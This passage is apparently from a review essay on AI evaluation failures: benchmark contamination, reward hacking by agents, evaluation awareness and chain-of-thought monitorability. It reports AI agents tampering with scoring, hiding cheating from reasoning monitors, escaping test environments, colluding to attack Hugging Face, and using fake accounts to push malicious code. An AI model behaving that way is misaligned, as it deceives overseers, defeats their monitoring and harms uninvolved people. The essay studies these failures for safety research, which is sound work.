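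OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three other models about the problems: OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID number.

The two faults made each other worse. In one problem, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report never mentioned. A programmer working only from the report would fail, but GPT-5.2 recalled from the project's release notes that the setting existed. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The audit shows that contamination helped on some problems, but it doesn't measure how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI's claim that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark is therefore plausible but unproven.

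OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July, as Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and an automated review identified 200.

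The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model cannot score 80.3% without passing some of the broken tasks. A few of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix would pass, but by OpenAI's counts there were too few to explain the score, so the models must sometimes have met unstated requirements, either by guessing correctly or from memory.

### Private, renewed and generated questions

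Keeping the questions private is the simplest protection, and GSM1k shows that a private test can expose contamination in a public one. But private questions can still leak. Zhang and colleagues had to send theirs to companies to test the companies' models, so they held a few back in case the rest leaked, and promised to publish everything by June 2025 at the latest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that models can also overfit to the format and subjects that are popular on a leaderboard, which hiding the questions does not prevent. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking a benchmark for broken tasks, so they have to trust its owner.

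Other benchmarks keep changing. LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources, which a model's training data is less likely to include. Some mathematics tests change the numbers in each problem every time someone runs them. Zhang and colleagues object that such variations cover only a tiny part of what a person could ask.

There is less evidence that these remedies work than that the problem exists. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the best models scored so similarly that the benchmark could barely separate them. This was true of 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so a new benchmark doesn't stay useful for long. The models may have mastered the material, so similar scores don't prove contamination. Either way, an organiser who replaces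 the questions once will probably soon have to do it again.

Competition organisers were quick to guard against test-set reuse. By February 2015 Kaggle was limiting resubmissions, rounding scores and keeping a private test set, four years before anyone measured the danger on a large scale and found it small. The response to contamination was slower. OpenAI published a measurement of it in 2020 but did not give up a leading benchmark because of it until 2026. Limiting submissions takes an organiser little effort and lowers nobody's published score. Removing contamination from a finished model requires retraining it, which OpenAI had judged too expensive in 2020, and dropping a benchmark means losing the score everyone uses to compare models.

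## Reward hacking: warnings since 2016 and the agents of 2026

A language model with access to a computer can look for a leaked answer during the test, so it doesn't need to remember one. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

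Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It is a shortcut taken by a system that acts. The pneumonia networks that Zech and colleagues studied could only use clues already in the X-rays. A system that acts can also change its surroundings, sometimes including the software that calculates its score. Rogero counts the pneumonia networks as examples of reward hacking too, because in both cases developers rewarded something they could measure instead of what they wanted.

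### The boat race

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the most. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well the boat raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

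The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought it raced better than people.

DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's circling as a fault in reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. These rewards can change which behaviour scores highest unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, designers assign each position s a value Φ(s), such as its distance along the track, and reward a move from s to s′ with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A boat that returns to its starting position then gains and loses equal amounts, so circling adds no reward. The CoastRunners targets, by contrast, gave the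 boat points on every lap. To use this remedy, designers must know how to measure progress at every step, which is easy on a race track but much harder for a task like writing software.

### What researchers expected in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) named reward hacking as one of five research problems six months before OpenAI described the boat. The paper describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that can close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or make more mess if it is rewarded for cleaning up. It traces such failures to general causes. For example, an agent usually sees only part of the result of its work, and a measure that normally tracks a goal can stop tracking it once an agent tries hard to maximise it.

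By 2016, agents had already exploited bugs to win video games, and a circuit that was supposed to keep time had evolved into a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex, and that an agent that found an easy source of reward would tend to keep using it. They also described a more speculative risk, that an agent with enough freedom to act could "in principle" tamper with whatever computes its reward. They thought that in the simple systems of 2016 such problems might not occur, or that developers could correct them without much harm.

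They also anticipated the objection that each case is one designer's mistake and the remedy is to choose a better reward. Experience seemed to support this objection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 first-hand anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions, about programs that improve through simulated evolution. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for speed over the ground, hoping for clever limbs, and got tall towers that fell over. Other researchers used an evolutionary program to repair faulty software. Their tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, so the repaired version returned an empty list. In another experiment, one candidate repair deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring software then gave every candidate full marks.

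In these repair experiments, the researchers changed the test or ruled out the trick, and eventually got working programs. Lehman and colleagues found that people in the field generally treated such results as a nuisance. Researchers fixed the bug, carried on, and told the story at conferences, so most cases were never published. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, also keeps a public list of examples. These collections made the problem easy to explain but may also have made it easy to dismiss, since most of the stories were funny and many ended with a fix.

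### Reward hacking in language models

The boat agent had no concept of a race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, contrasts it with o3, an OpenAI model that METR tested before its release. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

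On HCAST, a large set of METR's tasks, o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of attempts. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in at least 30% of attempts, and on one task it did so every time. METR suggests that this is partly because RE-Bench lets a model read the whole scoring program, although the tasks may also be harder. METR read only runs with suspiciously high scores, runs that another model had flagged, and all the runs on a few tasks, so it probably missed some cases.

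METR also added various instructions to one task and ran 20 attempts with each version.

| Added instruction | Attempts in which o3 planned to hack the reward |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table gives little evidence that any of the instructions helped. It also doesn't show that the second instruction backfired, because the gap between 80% and 95% is only three attempts.

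METR pays people to attempt the same tasks and rewards them for high scores, yet it knew of only one person who had cheated the way the models did. A few others had cheated in simpler ways, such as starting their clock late. Faults in the scoring therefore explain how o3 could cheat, but not why it cheated much more often than people.

### Does cheating in training lead to worse behaviour?

A model that cheats successfully during training earns more reward, so training makes cheating more likely. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in November 2025 that learning to reward hack also sharply increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from complex tasks. It worked better to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable there, so that hacking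 did not teach it to disobey, though nobody understands very well why this helps.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew could be cheated. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack in simulated security tests. Afterwards, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get the answers. However, it behaved well in tests with no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sabotage of research, unlike in the 2025 study. The model seemed to pursue a high score by almost any means and did not seem to have any other goal.

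Qi and colleagues meant the experiment to imitate a training run without Anthropic's usual precautions, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. Some models also seem less prone to it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less reward hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect Alibaba's Qwen 3 models tend not to carry reward hacking over from one problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

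### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a security benchmark. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. That same week, about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined in because it would help the other agents.

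Many of these agents had impossible tasks because the benchmark unintentionally included weaknesses that nobody could exploit. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the hidden text for any task. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the text and disqualify them, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the check or alter the records it would read. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and much less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

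Agents tampering with their own scoring, which Amodei and colleagues had speculated about, had thus become a practical problem. Their cleaning robot worked alone, but some of the agents in July risked failing their own tasks to test a trick for the others. In 2025 METR had called the cheating it saw "relatively benign (if annoying)" and thought that situations in which it could do substantial harm were "rather contrived", a judgment that looked too mild thirteen months later.

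The investigation had serious limits. Its three members spent six days at OpenAI and covered only one week of the activity. They could not run the main model themselves and relied heavily on other OpenAI models to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR states that no important omission went undisclosed. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of METR's report argued that an investigation on such terms should not be called independent.

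OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the main model was an internal prototype not intended for release. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often released models would do something similar. It is more informative about supervision, because OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

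### How cheating spreads between agents

Developers usually test one agent at a time, which can't reveal what agents pick up from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the main experiments, each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

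When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the teams produced these records themselves, and a problem on which one agent has cheated may be an easy one to cheat on. When Vaid planted the records, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate was already high without a cheat to copy, apparently because agents read in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated. So part of the difference between 7% and 94% comes from the instructions and not from the teammates. A planted cheat still had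 a large effect on other models, raising GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%.

Cheating spread even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record, 59 cheated too. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label works as permission. But a cheat in the record also shows other agents how to cheat, which would explain why they copied rejected ones.

Warnings worked better if they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. When the record had already labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

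The effect also depended on the task and the model. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the experiments can't show how much of the July attack was imitation.

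### From research topic to changes in training

Reward hacking was a research topic by June 2016, but developers took about nine years to start measuring it routinely. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* (Liu and Hu, 2026) collects the reward hacking figures from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025.

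Changes to training followed within about a year. Rogero reports that by February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team was blocking some of the ways its models cheated in training, and that the models tried to get around this. The incidents that summer had a larger effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models, too, had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It added tests based on the incidents, including a task with no permitted solution, and renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that rewarded bad behaviour.

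*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on these changes, describes a pause in Anthropic's riskier training and a similar two-week pause at OpenAI. Anthropic still released a new model, Fable 5.1, which the commentary assumes had finished training some time before, so releases seem to have changed less than training did.

Some evidence suggests that reward hacking has declined. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found less of it in Claude Opus 4 than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, compares two later models on tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

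| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked much less when told not to, unlike o3 in 2025. But the decline has not been steady. When Anthropic re-created one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation.

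The evidence also only partly supports Amodei and colleagues' prediction that reward hacking would become more common. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack rewards more often. In two comparisons they generally did, though each had one developer's models as an exception, and in a third they did so less often. The evidence that reward hacking methods have become more elaborate is much stronger.

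Some people still see this as ordinary debugging. One reader in the LessWrong discussion cited an estimate from METR's report that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit as intended, and called for OpenAI and others to retire the benchmark. Rogero does find general agreement that models cheat less when tests are harder to exploit. METR recommends fixing the scoring rather than punishing the model, because punishment may teach it to hide what it is doing.

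But OpenAI had tried debugging before the attack. Rogero recounts that its models had been misusing an internal software system for over two months before a crash in early July revealed it. OpenAI withdrew their access, repaired the faults they had used and continued training. Within days, agents had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. The researchers in Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes could safely fix one bug at a time because a creature that fell over instead of walking did no harm in the meantime.

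## Models that recognise tests, and training that hides their reasoning

METR could explain the July attack on Hugging Face because the agents had written out their reasoning as they worked. Safety testing relies heavily on such records, and it also assumes that a model behaves in a test as it will in use. Researchers warned that both could fail. Developers responded within months instead of decades, but both problems were worse at the end of 2026 than at the beginning.

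### Evaluation awareness

The pneumonia networks in Zech and colleagues' study gave an X-ray the same score whether it came from a researcher or a doctor. A language model, however, also reads its instructions and the files around it, which often show that the task is artificial. A model's recognition that it is probably being tested is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its safety scores will be good but will be poor evidence of how it behaves in use. Adding more test questions won't fix this, because the model can recognise those as tests too.

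The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI whose aims its makers would reject has a reason to behave well while they are testing it and can still shut it down. Like geneticists after Avery's work on DNA, researchers could do little with this idea for years, because they had no system to test it on.

That changed with the models of 2025. OpenAI writes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. It cites its own o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as examples.

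The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, began measuring directly whether models recognise tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They also recorded how often a model suggested, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and whether it could tell a test from real use. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell the difference, so a model that stops mentioning tests may still recognise them.

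UK AISI also tried to make its tests harder to recognise. It describes a tool, built on an existing testing program called Petri, that imitates the settings in which companies really use a model. This stage of uptake came very soon after the first models that could recognise a test.

### What 96% means

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to supervise models were weakening. One of its findings concerns Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had released the month before. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's work.

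The number is alarming, but a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, and it might then carry on exactly as it would have done anyway. All of those runs were also tests, so they don't show whether the model can tell tests from real work. That would require knowing how often it has the same suspicion during real work. A model that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to behave worse in use, since it would never think it was unobserved.

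Anthropic's assessment comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method the company reported for Mythos 5.2. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity as well as its text, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence of awareness is weak or the awareness is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a particular choice.

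| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% and the 96% come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other isn't valid. Still, the gap is roughly what one would expect if the model often considers that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility.

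*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* objects that the 43% figure measures only the share of transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice, not whether the choice became better or worse, or by how much. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, an outsider can't tell how far to discount the good results. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but it still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

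### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The simplest experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on two of Anthropic's models in a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

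| Model | Runs with cheating, ordinary prompt | Runs with cheating, extra line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The extra line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1. Four days earlier, the same researcher had reported in another post that models often continue to cheat when it is obvious that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 was apparently the first model to change its behaviour much. The result also matters for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and differ only in their safeguards.

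On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and hardly at all in most environments, while the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, cheated about 30% of the time. More worryingly, when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed scoring program, it cheated. It also misreported the numbers used in some of its solutions. Overall, it seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 did, and to behave better mainly where the trap was recognisable.

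The warning predicted this pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. The work took a couple of days, the extra line was tested in a single environment, and the comparison with ordinary work rests largely on one task, whose target score had been raised to make honest success difficult. A model might also take the extra line as a hint not to cheat. But in 2025, o3 kept cheating even after METR explicitly told it not to, so something had changed since then.

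Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software that others rely on. The targets were real people with no part in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used false identities to press a developer to approve the code.

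*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. To test whether this belief explained the attacks, the researchers also asked the model directly about the people it was dealing with. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

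The four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems are a less clear case. Anthropic explains that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. It was reasonable at first for the model to believe it was in a simulation, but it kept writing that it was in one after seeing clear evidence to the contrary.

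A model that thinks it is being tested may hide a fault, or it may do something harmful because it has decided that nobody will be hurt. Testers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will always be somewhat worse than the score. What a model writes about its beliefs is also unreliable, since it may have chosen the action first and justified it afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even when the model has reasoned that the situation is simulated. That seems sensible, particularly for models that have been wrong about whether a situation was simulated.

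Anthropic and UK AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, and therefore about whether the models have become safer.

### Why a penalty on reasoning can backfire

Most leading models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they act or answer. This turned out to be a good safety measure, though nobody designed it as one. OpenAI examined the reasoning of models that cheated at programming tasks and found that they often wrote out their plans, sometimes as explicitly as "Let's hack". A second model can read the reasoning and flag such passages, which is far easier than finding the cheat in thousands of lines of code.

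In March 2025 OpenAI warned against penalising the flagged passages during training to stop the model from planning to cheat. If a grader subtracts points for a written plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, but it can also cheat without writing the plan down and still get the reward for cheating.

In OpenAI's experiments, a light penalty on the chain of thought produced models that were more capable and better behaved, which made the idea attractive. With more training against the penalty, the models learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. A developer can't easily tell when a model has started hiding its intentions, because the evidence would be in the same reasoning it has learned to disguise. OpenAI therefore adopted a policy of leaving the chain of thought out of the reward.

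Many others in the industry shared the concern. By 18 December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had also provided a set of tests for monitorability, the property at stake. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The tests were published nine months after the warning, which is very fast compared with the other cases. Psychologists, for example, took about fifty years to begin increasing their sample sizes.

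### Google's accident

Google learned the effect of penalising a model's written reasoning from a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe the run, which was not part of any released model, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

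| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who had watched only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working very well. The solutions showed the opposite.

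The 61% is a fall in a count of words, and a model can discuss a hack in fewer or vaguer words without giving it up. Treating the figure as a fall in the number of openly discussed hacks would be a mistake, and would make the penalty appear to have nearly halved the cheating. Suppose the model committed 100 hacks at the start and mentioned 88.8 of them. A 61% fall would leave 34.6 mentioned hacks. At the end of training the model mentioned 63.6% of its hacks, so the total would be 34.6 / 0.636, or about 54.

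The features of the solutions are a better guide to the total number of hacks. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the features, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 80 of these and left 46 unmentioned, four times as many unmentioned hacks as at the start. This estimate is rough, because the features are signs of hacking and need not rise in exact proportion to it. The share of unmentioned hacks can't by itself show whether the total rose or fell, because it would rise in the same way in either case.

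In a similar run that Google used for comparison, the grader could not see the model's reasoning, and the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. The penalty therefore probably made the model stop mentioning hacking, rather than the model simply writing less as training went on, though the evidence is one small run with one comparison. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

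### The same error at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has had an accident similar to Google's. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) covers the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

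Anthropic had already found and reported a separate error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. It was much smaller but concentrated near the end of training, where it may have had more influence. Earlier still, Anthropic had exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to the reward system, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, which seemed to have kept its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had accidentally included some of that reasoning in the reward. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated scan found the error in the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Nobody outside the company could have known about the error, and it seems nobody inside knew before the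 scan.

In August Anthropic reported the same problem in two newer models. New controls were meant to bring the rate below 0.1%, according to a summary of the report carried by Webull, an investment platform.

| Models | Share of training episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, earlier error | less than 0.01% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | about 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |
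| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | at least 2.7% |

These percentages count the cases where a grader could have reacted to the reasoning, whether or not it did. A grader does no harm if a confession in the reasoning doesn't affect its score. OpenAI tested whether its graders were affected, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence. The graders gave much the same scores with and without access to the reasoning. Scores on OpenAI's tests of monitorability also stayed fairly constant during the affected training, and were the same when the company retrained one of the models.

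Redwood Research considered this moderately strong evidence that nothing important had changed, and estimated that it removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised. The review also describes a case that the evidence would miss. Suppose the model wrote that it wanted power in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader lowered its score for this only in those episodes. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 1.5% × 0.1%, or about 15 episodes in a million. The graders' average scores would hardly differ, but the model might learn never to mention such a goal, and researchers would lose the clearest sign that it had one.

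The review puts the chance of this sort of suppression at perhaps 3%. A better estimate would require knowing how much training the model received, because a weak pressure can add up over enough episodes, but OpenAI treats that information as a trade secret. OpenAI did show the draft to Redwood Research before publication and added most of the missing details the reviewers asked for, which is more than most authors in the earlier cases did for their critics.

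### Accepted as policy, missed in practice

The warning about written reasoning succeeded by the usual signs of uptake. Developers cited it and built tests for it, and OpenAI and Google made it a rule. Those two companies and a third then broke the rule or did what it forbids. The requirement also came before the routine check, which OpenAI built only about a year later, whereas most fields require a check only after some researchers have run it for years.

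The check isn't difficult. Redwood Research suggests that somebody at Anthropic could have read exactly what the reward system received in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes had the fault, the chance of it appearing in none of the 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching it. A program can look for such rare faults by changing only the written reasoning in an episode and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward system is receiving the reasoning.

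Redwood Research estimates that one person could have noticed the larger fault in a few hours, and that a reliable process for catching it would have taken a couple of weeks. Its explanation of the failure is openly speculative. Many groups probably built training environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody had the job of checking them all. Anthropic also relied little on written reasoning in its case that the models were safe, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. This differs from the neglect in psychology and search, where researchers knew about a check and chose not to run it. The people building these environments may have agreed with the warning and assumed that their own work complied.

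Even perfect compliance might not keep the reasoning informative. The review of OpenAI's accident mentions two other ways a model can learn to leave things out. Developers train new models partly on text written by older ones, which passes on their habits, and a penalty on a model's final answers can also change how it reasons. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that the accidents are not the main cause.

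More capable models also need to write out less of their reasoning. UK AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. Until recently, the best models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, 凤凰网 reports. Newer models were also better than older ones at keeping a particular subject out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI did not measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

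In their own reports, Google also acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI describes a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less when told they are being monitored. In May 2026, UK AISI predicted that the foundations of oversight would probably erode. Seven months later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported that many of the properties they track were weakening, some faster than expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning.

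A decline in written reasoning would also make evaluation awareness harder to measure. In one test, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and researchers know of this suspicion only because the model wrote it down. If a later model mentions tests half as often, researchers will have to find out whether it recognises tests less often or just writes about them less. Anthropic's method of reading a model's internal activity may help, since it depends less on the text, but the company is not sure that the method finds everything. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

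## What delayed the warnings, and what ended the delay

Citations alone did little to get a warning heeded, as Armstrong and colleagues' survey of weak baselines in search shows. The cases differ much more in how long other researchers took to run the test a warning called for and make it routine.

| Warning | First stated | Others ran the test | Routine or required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' samples are too small | 1962 | Few did for 50 years | Not yet; in 30% of articles after about 60 years |
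| Cell lines are mislabelled | 1966 | Within 11 years | After 44 years, at one journal |
| Reused test sets inflate scores | 1997 or earlier | After about 22 years, on a large scale | By 2015, on Kaggle |
| Gene studies leak test data | 2002 | Some groups already did | On a checklist after 5 years, without enforcement |
| Photograph datasets do not represent the world | 2006 | A few within 5 years | Not after 20 years |
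| New search methods beat only weak baselines | 2009 | After 7 years | Partly, after 10 years |
| Models may behave well only in tests | 2014 | After about 11 years | After about 12 years, at some developers |
| Models can answer questions about pictures without the picture | 2015 | Within a year | Organisers replaced the test within 2 years |
| Agents earn rewards in unintended ways | 2016 | Within a year, in games | After about 9 years, at Anthropic |
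| X-ray models recognise the hospital | 2018 | Within 2 years | Not after 6 years |
| Benchmark answers leak into training text | 2020 | Within 3 years | Not after 6 years |
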